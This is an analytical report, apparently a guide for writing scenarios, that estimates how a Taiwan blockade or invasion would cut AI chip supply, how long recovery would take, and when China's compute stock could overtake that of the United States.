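The second condition may fail on the first day. *How China Could Blockade Taiwan*, by Lin, Hart and colleagues, describes three versions of a blockade. The harshest opens with missile strikes, the second relies on mines at the entrances to the main ports, and the third uses neither. China tries to control the air as well as the sea in all three, and the two milder versions include a formal no-fly zone. Enforcing one would be politically damaging. War on the Rocks' *A Chinese Economic Blockade of Taiwan Would Fail or Launch a War* points out that China would have to threaten to shoot down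 civilian airliners carrying chips. A scenario should therefore state what it assumes about air freight, which determines whether deliveries end in the first week or continue for two months.

If planes can't fly, the packaging plants soon run out of HBM. The fabs may keep making logic dies until they run short of chemicals, spare parts or power. TSMC can package those dies after the blockade, though its packaging lines will limit how fast it can catch up.

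Delayed shipments have a much smaller effect than lost production. Suppose a complete blockade lasts 20 weeks in 2028 and the fabs keep working for the first eight. In that time they produce dies for about 15 million H100e, which customers eventually receive. The other 12 weeks' output, about 23 million H100e, is lost, as is any production lost while the fabs restart. If the same blockade lasted only six weeks, it would delay about 11 million H100e and might prevent almost no production. Eight weeks is optimistic, however, because it is based on how long coal would last, and chemicals could run out sooner.

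### What the blockade wargames found

Cancian's 26 games varied how far each side was willing to escalate. China could board ships, attack them with submarines and mines, attack openly at sea, or fight a wider war that included strikes on Taiwan. Taiwan could keep its forces close to home or send them out to fight, and the United States could stay out, escort convoys or attack targets in mainland China.

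In 21 games, the project staff fixed both sides' escalation levels and played 20 weeks in one-week turns. In the other five, outside experts, including retired generals and admirals, chose their own moves over three to five weeks of game time. Two of those five escalated to American missile strikes on mainland China and Chinese missile strikes on Guam and Japan.

The table converts some results into power for chipmaking by interpolating between the levels in Cancian's model. The convoy result comes from a presentation of the study, CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025).

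| China | Taiwan and the United States | Electricity in Taiwan | Power for chip and electronics factories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boards ships | Taiwan holds back | Below 50% from week 9 | Under 80% and falling |
| Boards ships | Taiwan's military attacks the boarding ships | Lowest point 61%; normal conditions by week 14 | Close to normal |
| Submarines and mines | Taiwan holds back | About 30% from week 8 | About a third |
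| Submarines and mines | Taiwan fights back alone | About 80% for six weeks, a third by week 10 | About 40% from week 10 |
| Open attacks at sea | US and Taiwanese warships escort convoys | Lowest point 35%; 100% by week 20 | About 45% at the lowest point |

In most games with US intervention, US convoys kept Taiwan supplied, though often with huge losses. Without US intervention, Taiwan could beat the Chinese coast guard but not the Chinese navy. Taiwan did much better in a version of the submarine game in which it had prepared. It still had 75% of its electricity after 20 weeks, but it lost over 1,000 merchant ships. Crews probably would not keep sailing at that rate of loss.

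The results suggest that many blockades would reduce chipmaking without ending it. This matters for AI because a government with limited electricity could shut down older production lines and keep the most advanced ones going. The games can't show whether it would, because they model chips and electronics as a single industry, with no separate figures for TSMC's 3-nanometre lines, packaging or HBM. They also measure how much electricity the factories get, but a fab with enough electricity could still stop if a machine broke down and the engineer who could repair it couldn't travel from the Netherlands.

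### Invasion with the fabs intact but idle

In an invasion, fuel reserves would hardly matter at first because chip production would stop before they ran out. In scenarios published in February 2026, Bloomberg Economics describes several ways a war could stop the fabs without a missile hitting them. Cyberattacks or cut undersea cables could disable their utilities, and engineers may not want to go to work while the island is under attack. China would probably also impose a blockade, which would end exports and keep out supplies.

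For a scenario, the main difference between an invasion and a blockade is that no stock of unfinished chips builds up during an invasion. If fabs stop in the first few days, production is lost for the whole period of fighting. A 20-week war in 2028 would mean the loss of about 38 million H100e before the restart, compared with 23 million for the 20-week blockade above.

CSIS also wargamed a Chinese invasion 24 times for *The First Battle of the Next War*. Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the landing in most scenarios, but lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. The games were set in 2026 and moved in turns of three and a half days, and most covered three to four weeks, according to Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis*.

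The war games support a scenario in which Taiwan keeps control of its fabs, but they provide almost no evidence about when those fabs would produce chips again. They are designed to find out who wins the battle, and they end with Taiwan's economy "devastated" without estimating the effect on chipmaking. Chip production could stop for longer than the three or four weeks of fighting.

The branch also needs an assumption about who controls the fabs afterwards. Bloomberg Economics thinks Washington might extend its export controls to Taiwan if China took over the island's chip industry. Even undamaged fabs could then be unable to get foreign parts and engineers. If Nvidia or Google couldn't use the fabs, they would lose the same chip supply as if the fabs had been destroyed.

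### Invasion with the fabs destroyed or disabled

Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial areas, so Bloomberg Economics thinks some damage to fabs may be unavoidable even if China uses precision weapons. One side might also wreck the fabs deliberately to keep the other from using them. A fab can stop working without much visible damage, because its clean rooms and lithography machines are far more delicate than its walls.

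Damage to the electricity grid can have the same effect. Cancian based the model's attacks on power stations partly on Russia's campaign in Ukraine, and the games that included them had some of the lowest electricity production. Taiwan is in a worse position than Ukraine because it has no land borders for neighbours to send supplies across. If the grid needs many months of repairs, undamaged fabs belong in this category too.

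A scenario in which plants are destroyed still needs to specify what share of the fabs and of the packaging plants is lost. If a war destroys half of Taiwan's leading-edge fabs and none of its packaging plants, the surviving fabs limit output. If it destroys half of the packaging plants, TSMC may be able to send dies to plants abroad. In the worst case, all of Taiwan's production is lost. If that production is 85% of the slowing baseline's flow, the loss is about 99 million H100e in 2028 and 159 million in 2029, and losses continue until replacement fabs are running.

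### What the economic estimates leave out

Bloomberg Economics modelled five paths for the next five years: war between the United States and China, a blockade, higher tensions, the status quo and rapprochement. It estimated how lost chips, lost trade and falling financial markets would affect GDP.

| First-year loss of GDP | World | Taiwan | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 9.6% ($10.6 trillion) | 40% | 11% | 6.6% |
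| Blockade | 5.3% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 3.2% |

Higher tensions cost the world only 0.2%. Taiwan's 40% loss in a war is an assumption taken from other modern conflicts.

Both the war and the blockade last a full year in the model, to make them easier to compare. Bloomberg Economics thinks a war of a few months is plausible and expects a blockade to end much sooner than a year. The chip estimates also assume that factories lose output in proportion to their chip supply. A blockade therefore cuts production of advanced electronics by about 60% and of cars and home appliances by 30%. In a war, China also stops exporting its own chips, and the losses outside China rise to 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home appliances. If every industry that uses chips stopped completely, the cost of a war would exceed 15% of world GDP.

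Other cost estimates vary widely, mostly because they describe different events, so a figure means little without its scenario. Cancian cites an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group of about 2% of world GDP for a blockade without lethal force, and a 2016 RAND study that implies as much as 15% for a long, severe war.

These figures can't be converted into lost compute. The 60% cut for advanced electronics comes from Taiwan's 62% share of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processor chips. That share is based on 2024 data and covers chips for phones and PCs as well as AI chips, which depend on TSMC much more heavily. If production halted for a year in 2028, a 62% cut would remove 73 million H100e from the slowing baseline, and an 85% cut would remove 99 million.

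GDP also doesn't distinguish the stock of installed chips from the flow of new ones. A phone maker that can't get chips loses sales immediately, but a data centre full of working chips can keep training and running models throughout the war. However, Bloomberg Economics warns that a crisis could lower AI companies' share prices and the investment that depends on them. Developers might then cancel data centres that they had the chips to fill, which would reduce running compute sooner than the halt in chip supply would.

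### Buffers outside Taiwan

Compute can keep growing for a while after Taiwan stops shipping chips, because earlier shipments are still on their way to data centres. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories across the whole economy to run out within weeks. AI has three main buffers, and reliable figures for any of them are hard to find.

- **Chips in transit.** These are usually on a plane for only a few days. If the whole journey takes a week, about 1.2 million H100e would be in transit at the average rate of the 2027 baseline.
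- **Chips in server factories.** Plants in Mexico and the United States can finish the servers for which they already have parts. Each week's worth of chips at these plants adds another 1.2 million H100e, but a server that lacks a cheap Taiwanese component may have to wait.
- **Chips delivered but not yet installed.** This is probably the largest buffer. If chips wait three months on average for a place in a data centre, it holds about 15 million H100e.

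With these assumptions, if a halt began in January 2028, data centres wouldn't start switching on fewer chips until about April. HBM in South Korean warehouses is a much weaker buffer, because it is useless for AI without processors. TSMC's Arizona fabs can supply some of those processors if a plant outside Taiwan can package them.

The baseline stock already includes delivered chips, so adding the third buffer to it would count those chips twice. The buffer changes when a halt begins to affect AI companies, but not how many chips they eventually lose.

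A power shortage makes this buffer larger. In the mild power branch, 58 million H100e of delivered chips have no electricity at the end of 2028, equal to half a year's deliveries. If a six-month halt began the next day, data centres could keep switching on chips at the planned rate until mid-2029.

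## Estimating how long a fabrication halt lasts

A fabrication halt begins when Taiwan stops making leading-edge chips or can no longer ship them. For AI companies, it ends only when the flow of new compute is back on its earlier path, which may be years after a blockade or war is over. A recovery curve shows the flow in each year until then:

flow = existing output outside Taiwan + restarted output in Taiwan + output from replacement fabs

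On the first day of a halt, global chip production falls to what fabs outside Taiwan already make. Taiwanese fabs that survive can restart within months, but replacing lost ones takes years.

### Chipmaking outside Taiwan in late 2026

Over 90% of TSMC's capacity is in Taiwan, according to *TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025). Its most advanced fabs abroad are in Phoenix, Arizona, where it plans to spend $265 billion. The table combines dates from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), 张, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The wafer figures come from PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a secondary source, and are less certain.

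| TSMC fab | Process | Wafers a month | Status | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona 1 | 4 nm | 10,000–30,000 | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Arizona 2 | 3 nm, some 5 nm | Target of 50,000 | Installing machines | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Arizona 3 | 2 nm and A16, its successor | Not public | Machines due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Arizona 4 | 2 nm and A16 | Not public | Site preparation under way by July 2026 | No date |
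| Arizona 5 | More advanced than A16 | Not public | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| Japan 2 | 3 nm | Not public | In preparation | 2028 |

TSMC is also considering a site in Texas and discussing the use of Terafab, a chip plant planned by Elon Musk, on the condition that TSMC operates it. Neither is likely to matter before 2030.

Samsung makes advanced chips in South Korea and is equipping its fab in Texas, and Intel makes its own processors in Arizona on its 18A process. Neither company publishes how many leading-edge wafers it produces, and neither makes more than a small share of AI chips.

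To compare TSMC's fabs with the baseline, a writer has to convert wafers into H100e. Nvidia's largest dies measure close to 800 mm², so a wafer holds perhaps 60 good ones. A B200 uses two dies and counts as about 2.3 H100e:

H100e per wafer = 60 / 2 × 2.3 ≈ 69

At that rate, the 28 million H100e of 2026 require only about 34,000 wafers a month. The first Arizona fab may make nearly that many, but most of its wafers aren't for AI. Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the fab in 2026. If each measures about 100 mm², Apple uses roughly 14,000 wafers a month, or fewer if many of the chips are small. In a crisis, the quickest way to make more AI processors outside Taiwan would be to switch this capacity from phone chips to AI processors. A fab making 20,000 wafers a month entirely for AI would supply about 17 million H100e a year.

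Those processors would still need packaging. Nvidia's GB300 chips from Arizona go to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging, according to a July report, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (Saleem, 2026). TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona and began early construction of the first in 2026, but it has not said when that plant will open.

The 85% cut used in the examples so far leaves about 18 million H100e in 2028. Huawei would supply 7 million of these if it kept its 6% share of the total before the cut. The remaining 11 million or so would require about 13,000 Arizona wafers a month, which is feasible, and about 28,000 packaging wafers a month, judging by what TSMC's capacity at the end of 2025 could support. Probably nobody outside Taiwan will have that much spare packaging capacity in 2028. Samsung and Intel have their own packaging methods, but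 companies would have to adapt chips designed for CoWoS. An 85% cut therefore assumes that packaging plants abroad take over quickly. If none do, only Huawei's share remains and the cut is about 94%.

### Restarting fabs that survive

Gelsinger's figure of at least 90 days is a reasonable minimum for an undamaged fab that has stopped. Wafers spend months inside a fab, and a sudden stop can ruin the unfinished ones. Engineers also have to bring each machine back within its tolerances before the line can make usable chips.

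Because finished chips reach customers weeks after their dies are made, a blockade can cause two separate gaps in deliveries. Suppose a blockade stops fabs, packaging and exports for 13 weeks, and the fabs then return steadily to full output over another 13. When the blockade begins, about 16 weeks' worth of dies are between the fab and the customer. After it ends, those chips arrive at the normal rate for 16 weeks. Deliveries then stop and take 13 weeks to recover, because the next chips to arrive are those made while the fabs were restarting. A writer who assumes that the shortage ends with the blockade would miss this second gap.

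Restarting production could take much longer if even a few machines were damaged. Yadav and Reason, in a report for the Bristol AI Safety Centre, consider how Taiwan might deny its fabs to an invader. They think a threat to demolish the fabs would not be credible, but that sabotage is more plausible. Staff could contaminate the mirrors in EUV machines or spoil the photomasks, the plates that carry each chip's pattern. Individual engineers might do this even if the government told them not to. A chip designer can have new masks made from its design files, but repairing a ruined EUV machine requires parts and specialists from ASML.

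Losing the engineers may be harder to recover from. Yadav and Reason note that lithography machines might not work properly for even a day without someone to look after them. They also warn that engineers evacuated during a war might take jobs abroad and not return. TSMC has over 83,000 employees, 87% of them in Taiwan, so only about 11,000 work elsewhere.

### Replacing fabs that don't survive

TSMC's construction in Arizona is the best guide to building time. According to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet*, TSMC began work on the third fab in April 2025 and expects to start moving in machines 29 months later. At the second fab, volume production follows the first machines by about nine months. At that pace, the third fab could start volume production in mid-2028, a little over three years after construction began, though TSMC publicly promises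 it only by the end of the decade. This agrees well with Wei's three to five years.

TrendForce reports a much shorter time, saying that TSMC has cut construction in the United States from about three years to 1.5–2 years, mainly by speeding up the clean rooms and their electrical and mechanical systems. That figure probably leaves out most of the work of installing machines and raising output. Building this quickly also depends on Taiwan. TSMC is sending more staff from there to Arizona, and Patel and colleagues report that three of the five main construction companies on the site are Taiwanese. After a war, TSMC might not be able to send anyone. Permits also take about twice as long in the United States, although a government could waive some of them in an emergency.

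**EUV machines** would limit how many fabs could open at once. If ASML meets its production plans, chipmakers should have about 360 by the end of 2027. Yadav and Reason cite a 2022 estimate that TSMC owned half of ASML's machines. If that share also holds for EUV, and nine in ten of TSMC's are in Taiwan, a war could destroy about 160. At 85 a year, ASML would need 1.9 years to replace them if every new machine were a replacement, or 3.8 years if half went to memory makers and other customers. The machines would arrive while the new fabs were being built, so replacing them would add less than these 1.9 to 3.8 years to the total delay.

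**Process knowledge** is harder to replace because much of it isn't written down. When TSMC opened its first American fab, WaferTech, in Washington state in the late 1990s, nearly every cost was higher than expected, and coordination with headquarters in Taiwan became strained. It took four years to get operations running normally, and profit margins on identical products stayed 20–25% lower than in Taiwan. Arizona has gone much better. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's Arizona business said the share of working chips there was about four percentage points higher than at comparable Taiwanese fabs. But Patel and colleagues point out that Taiwan had already been making 4 nm chips for more than two years, and that Arizona began with small chips, which are less likely to contain a defect. Arizona's success shows that TSMC can copy a mature process while its Taiwanese engineers are available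 to help, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could develop the next process without them.

Getting a chip design to work on another manufacturer's process also takes years, according to Stratechery. Even if Samsung and Intel offered spare capacity immediately, they might not make Nvidia's or Google's chips for two years or more. Moving a design to a TSMC fab abroad should be quicker, though customers would still have to test and approve it on the new line and compete for capacity there. CNAS reports that customers had booked all the capacity of TSMC's fourth Arizona fab before construction began.

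Most of TSMC's raw-material suppliers have no plant in Arizona, so its fab there relies largely on Asia for materials. A halt in Taiwan could therefore reduce output in Arizona too, when that output would be most needed. The Arizona fab also depends on an outside company, Linde, for its industrial gases, whereas TSMC's Taiwanese fabs have their own systems. When Linde's plant failed in 2025, impure gas ruined wafers worth millions of dollars, and the fab's quarterly profit fell from $140 million to $1.4 million.

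### Why estimates range from 20 months to 15 years

The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites two very different estimates. The first, from a report, is that other firms would catch up with TSMC in 20 months. The second, from a discussion, is that microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

The post doesn't name the report behind the shorter estimate or give its assumptions. But 20 months is less than TSMC needs to build a fab and raise its output, so the estimate is very unlikely to include the time needed to replace Taiwan's capacity. It probably measures the technology gap, meaning the time until Samsung's or Intel's best existing lines can make chips as good as TSMC's. A rival could close that gap and still make only a small fraction of the chips TSMC does.

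The 15-year estimate comes from a 2022 discussion of a scenario in which Taiwan's whole chip industry is lost, including suppliers and access to its engineers. One participant thought that new fabs elsewhere would take at least a few years to build, and that the lost knowledge would leave the industry a decade or more behind. Patel and colleagues write that restoring advanced chipmaking from zero would take "decades", but they don't show how they reached that estimate.

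| Estimate | What has to recover | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months | Probably the quality of rivals' chips | Rivals' fabs, staff and suppliers |
| 3–5 years (Wei) | One new fab at full output | TSMC, its engineers and its suppliers |
| About 15 years | The whole Taiwanese industry | Little of Taiwan's knowledge or supply chain |
| "Decades" (Patel and colleagues) | All advanced chipmaking | Nothing |

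The longest estimates are too pessimistic for AI chips in 2028. Fabs in Arizona have made 4 nm chips in volume since 2024 and should be making 3 nm chips by 2028, so a return to early-2000s technology is no longer realistic unless the war also reaches fabs in the United States, South Korea and Japan. AI also needs few wafers compared with phones and PCs, and its buyers can pay more. The 20-month estimate is too short for a full recovery, but it is plausible for the first designs moved to Samsung or Intel.

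### Three recovery curves

All three curves start in January 2028 and use the slowing baseline, with growth held at 1.3 times a year after 2030. The assumed cut in the first year is 85%.

In the **three-month stoppage**, the fabs are idle for 13 weeks and recover over the next 13. Taiwan loses 19.5 weeks of output, or 37 million H100e. Construction stops too, so new capacity in Taiwan arrives three months late from then on. CNAS has run a strategy game based on a disruption of similar length, two months, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Chip Production Disrupted For Two Months In Imaginary Simulation Studying Competition*.

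In the **two-year halt**, Taiwan makes no AI chips in 2028 or 2029, but most of its fabs and engineers survive. Output returns steadily during 2030, and Taiwan then follows its original path two years late. Fabs elsewhere supply 15% of the baseline in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 30% from 2030. That percentage doesn't rise further because customers return to Taiwan. The curve leaves out any unfinished chips stranded by the halt, which would be two years old by the time they arrived.

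In the **permanent loss** scenario, Taiwan's fabs never restart. Output elsewhere follows the same path to 2030, then rises to 40% of the baseline in 2031 and 50% in 2032 as emergency fabs that were begun in 2028 start to open.

| Year | Baseline | Three-month stoppage | Two-year halt | Permanent loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 117 | 80 | 18 | 18 |
| 2029 | 187 | 172 | 37 | 37 |
| 2030 | 243 | 231 | 123 | 73 |
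| 2031 | 316 | 301 | 254 | 127 |
| 2032 | 411 | 391 | 330 | 206 |
| Stock, end of 2030 | 654 | 590 | 285 | 235 |
| Stock, end of 2032 | 1,381 | 1,282 | 869 | 568 |

(Millions of H100e. The yearly rows show new flow.)

By the end of 2030, the stock of compute is 10% below the baseline after the three-month stoppage, 56% below after the two-year halt and 64% below after the permanent loss. The last two figures are close, so whether Taiwan's fabs survive matters little in a scenario that ends in 2030. By the end of 2032, the shortfall is 37% after the two-year halt and 59% after the permanent loss. Even after a permanent loss, the world adds more compute in 2030 than it did in 2027, because chips improve and production elsewhere grows.

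The shares for output outside Taiwan are judgements, but the wafer figures provide a check. In 2030, the permanent-loss curve requires about 58 million H100e from outside both Taiwan and China. At 69 H100e a wafer, that takes 70,000 wafers a month, nearly the full design capacity of the first two Arizona fabs. If compute per wafer grows by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Dean assumed, it takes only 21,000 wafers a month. Packaging is a bigger risk than wafers. If the share supplied from outside Taiwan rises only half as fast as assumed, the permanent loss leaves the 2032 stock 69% below the baseline instead of 59%.

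A writer who moves the halt to a later year should also change the 85%. TSMC plans to make about 30% of its chips at 2 nm and beyond in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips*, though the date is open. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* reports that TSMC's total 2 nm capacity should exceed 100,000 wafers a month by 2029. The US share would then be at least 30,000 wafers a month, almost as many as all AI processors need in 2026. A halt in the early 2030s would therefore remove a smaller share of the world's new compute than one in 2028, if the chips can be packaged in Arizona by then.

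## Calculating who leads after a halt: installed chips against new chips

A halt in Taiwan stops the flow of new chips to American companies but leaves them with the chips they already have. China starts with a much smaller stock, but some of its new chips come from its own fabs. Which country leads a few years later depends on how long the American stock lasts and how fast Chinese production grows.

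### The equation

A country's stock of compute follows a simple rule:

next year's stock = this year's stock × (1 − loss rate) + new flow

The loss rate is the share of chips that fail or are retired each year. The baseline leaves it out, but in a long halt it determines how fast the leader's stock shrinks.

Epoch AI's latest estimate is that the world's compute grows by a factor of 2.6 each year. If that growth would have continued, a complete one-year halt leaves the world with 1 / 2.6, or about 38%, of the compute it would otherwise have had. A two-year halt leaves 1 / 2.6², or about 15%. If a tenth of the chips also fail each year, the figures drop to 35% and 12%.

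When two countries lose the same chip supplier, the ratio of their installed compute stays the same. If one has 72 units and the other has 10, and neither gets any more, the first has 7.2 times as much after one year and after three. The ratio changes only if one of them has another source of chips or if its chips wear out faster.

### How much compute each country has

The United States hosts 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China hosts about 10%, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. American companies probably control more than 72%, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle alone owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Location is the safer measure for a war scenario, because a government can seize any data centre on its own territory.

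Roughly a third of China's compute consists of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e of smuggled compute by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from shipments that prosecutors or journalists believe went missing on the way to their official buyers, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China by how many chips each one sells, and gives about 700,000, which is close to the first result for an illegal trade. The largest unknown is how much smuggling comes to light. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, with a plausible range of 10% to 80%.

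The same work can be used to estimate China's whole stock. Publicly alleged smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100e, which Epoch AI says is about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. China therefore bought legally or made about 1.2 million. Adding all the chips estimated to have been smuggled gives China about 1.9 million H100e at the start of 2026, or 11% of the world's 17 million, which fits the customs data well. This total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which they could lose access to on the first day of a war.

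### What China can make itself

*Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of Chinese production. It projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e, compared with 23 million H100e from Nvidia. The newest model, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many operations per second as an H100. Memory is the main limit on Huawei's production.

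| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory than HBM, which Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

(The last column counts each 950 as half an H100 and assigns the rest of the 880,000 to the 910C.)

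About 43% of Huawei's output in 2026 therefore depends on foreign HBM. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million HBM stacks before US export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects them to use up that stockpile in 2026. After that, Huawei will have only smuggled HBM and whatever HBM China can make.

Most Chinese HBM comes from ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest memory maker. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. But many of those wafers may produce little usable memory. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports that CXMT plans to begin making HBM3E, the generation before HBM4, although only 20–30% of its output has worked so far.

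Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Huawei gets about two-thirds of China's HBM in this calculation, so all Chinese chip designers together might make 1.5 million. A policy paper by Anthropic cites an estimate in which Huawei also falls further behind, from 4% of Nvidia's total compute in 2026 to about 2% later, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

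These figures are far below the 7 million H100e that Huawei would make in 2028 if it kept its 6% share of world output. With the lower figures, a halt that year would remove about 99% of the world's new compute instead of 94%, assuming no packaging plant outside Taiwan could help.

Chinese output could grow much faster after 2028. In an optimistic case, Epoch AI assumes that by the end of 2030 China processes 2 million memory wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12–18 million H100e that year. Another estimate puts China's memory capacity at 1.4 million wafers a month, which would reduce the range to about 8–13 million.

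The next limit could be SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes Huawei's processors. It has no EUV machines, and its best process fits half as many transistors per unit area as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Huawei reportedly got many of the processor dies for its 2025 chips from TSMC through a shell company, so SMIC is only now taking over most of the die production.

Sales provide a rough check on recent growth. Huawei expects AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Revenue would therefore grow 1.6 times, while Epoch AI's chip counts imply growth of 1.9 times. For a scenario lasting several years, 1.5 to 2 times a year is a reasonable range, though the loss of stockpiled HBM could interrupt growth in 2027. Huawei plans to launch two versions of its next chip, the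 Ascend 960, in the first and third quarters of 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960 should be about twice as powerful as the 950, but Huawei still needs enough memory to make it.

With these figures, a writer can estimate China's stock at the start of a halt in 2028. Huawei makes about 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so Chinese designers should add about 1.1 million H100e in 2026. Smugglers brought in about 480,000 in 2025. If smuggling continues at that pace and 2027 matches 2026, China will have about 5 million H100e at the end of 2027. This is under 5% of the baseline's 107 million, so applying China's 10% share since 2022 would give it twice as much compute as this estimate. A large increase in legal imports would raise the figure, but Tom's Hardware quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as saying that the company's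 share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero.

### How long chips last

According to The Chip Letter, the big cloud companies usually expect to use their chips for four to six years, but some critics think two or three is more realistic. The disagreement is partly about whether chips wear out physically or stop being worth running.

There is little evidence that AI chips have very short physical lives. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traced the popular claim that they last "three years at the most" to an anonymous interviewee, who was probably paid to answer an investment research firm's questions. Records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019, suggest much longer lives. In its best-cooled cabinets, over 95% of the graphics chips survived three years. Over 90% of those in the coolest positions survived six years, as did over 60%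 of those in the warmest positions in the same section, which works out to annual losses of about 2% and 8% respectively. Amazon's cloud division said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. But modern chips use more power and run hotter than Titan's, so they may fail sooner.

Reported failure rates are higher in recent data centres. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* cites a Meta study that found an annual rate of 9%. IBM's hardware failure rate was 2–5% a month, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on keeping AI models running when chips fail. If all these failures were permanent, IBM would lose 22–46% of its hardware a year, but many need only a repair by the manufacturer. Repairs can require spare parts, however, and some of those come from Taiwan, so a fault that takes a week to fix today could put a server out of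 use for the whole halt.

Failures also reduce the compute available at any moment. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) studied two and a half years of errors on a supercomputer with A100 and H100 chips, and projected that operators of larger systems would need 5–20% more chips than the work itself requires. This extra requirement affects both countries. It shouldn't count as a yearly loss, because most of the failed chips return to work.

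Retiring chips early makes much more economic sense in normal times than in a halt. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power earns more by replacing old chips with more efficient ones. During a halt, hardly any new chips are available, and the old ones become more valuable because compute is scarce. Owners would probably keep running chips they would otherwise have scrapped.

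A loss rate of 10% a year is therefore a cautious assumption. It is higher than the rates at Titan and close to Meta's, and it allows for some repairs being impossible without Taiwanese parts. At that rate, half of the chips are lost after about six and a half years.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the United States has 72 units of compute and gets no new chips, while China has 10 units and makes 2 more in the first year. Suppose also that no chips wear out. These numbers are illustrative, chosen to match the two countries' shares since 2022. The table shows each country's stock at the end of each year.

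| Year | US, no new chips | US, 5 new units a year | China, output grows 1.5 times a year | China, output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 72 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 72 | 77 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 72 | 82 | 15 | 16 |
| 3 | 72 | 87 | 20 | 24 |
| 4 | 72 | 92 | 26 | 40 |
| 5 | 72 | 97 | 36 | 72 |
| 6 | 72 | 102 | 52 | 136 |
| 7 | 72 | 107 | 74 | 264 |

If Chinese output doubles every year, the two stocks are equal after exactly five years. If it grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, China overtakes in the seventh year. If the US still adds a small flow of 5 units a year, China doesn't catch up until the sixth year, even with output doubling.

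When the United States gets no new chips, the time it takes China to catch up is

years = ln(1 + (g − 1) × gap / first year's output) / ln(g)

where g is the yearly growth factor of Chinese output and the gap is the difference between the stocks, here 62. Because of the logarithm, large errors in the starting numbers have little effect when growth is fast. Halving China's first-year output to 1 unit delays the doubling case by only about a year. The growth rate matters more, and it is also harder to forecast.

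China still looks far behind for most of the period. In the doubling case, its stock is a third of the American stock after three years and equal to it after five. The existing stock would therefore appear to protect the leader in a scenario that ends in the third year, but not in one that runs for six.

### The same calculation with sourced inputs

For a halt that begins in January 2028, the United States has 72% of the baseline's 107 million H100e, or 77 million. China has 5 million and makes 1.5 million in the first year. Both lose 10% of their stock each year.

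The table uses three growth paths for Chinese output. The fastest reaches 22 million H100e in 2030 and then doubles every year. The 2030 figure combines the middle of Epoch AI's optimistic range for Huawei with a proportional amount from other Chinese designers. The United States gets either no new chips or 9 million H100e a year, about four-fifths of what non-Chinese fabs outside Taiwan might supply in 2028.

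| Growth of Chinese output | China overtakes if the US gets no new chips | China overtakes if the US gets 9 million H100e a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times a year | 2034 | 2036 |
| Doubling every year | 2032 | 2033 |
| Epoch AI's optimistic case to 2030, then doubling | 2031 | 2032 |

Even on the fastest path, China takes four years to overtake the United States. After a two-year halt in which the United States adds no new chips, it still has 62 million H100e, while China has 8 million if its output doubles and 11 million on the fastest path.

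Both columns are pessimistic about American supply after the first few years. If Taiwan's fabs never restart, but replacement fabs open on the path the permanent-loss curve assumes and four-fifths of their non-Chinese output goes to the United States, the United States has about 325 million H100e at the end of 2032. China has at most 154 million. The loss of Taiwan would therefore put China ahead by 2032 only if efforts to replace Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants also failed.

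The halt would help China by shrinking the US lead. On the slowing baseline, which has no halt, the United States would have about 470 million H100e at the end of 2030, roughly 30 times China's stock if Chinese output doubled every year. With a complete halt from 2028, the United States would have about four times China's stock.

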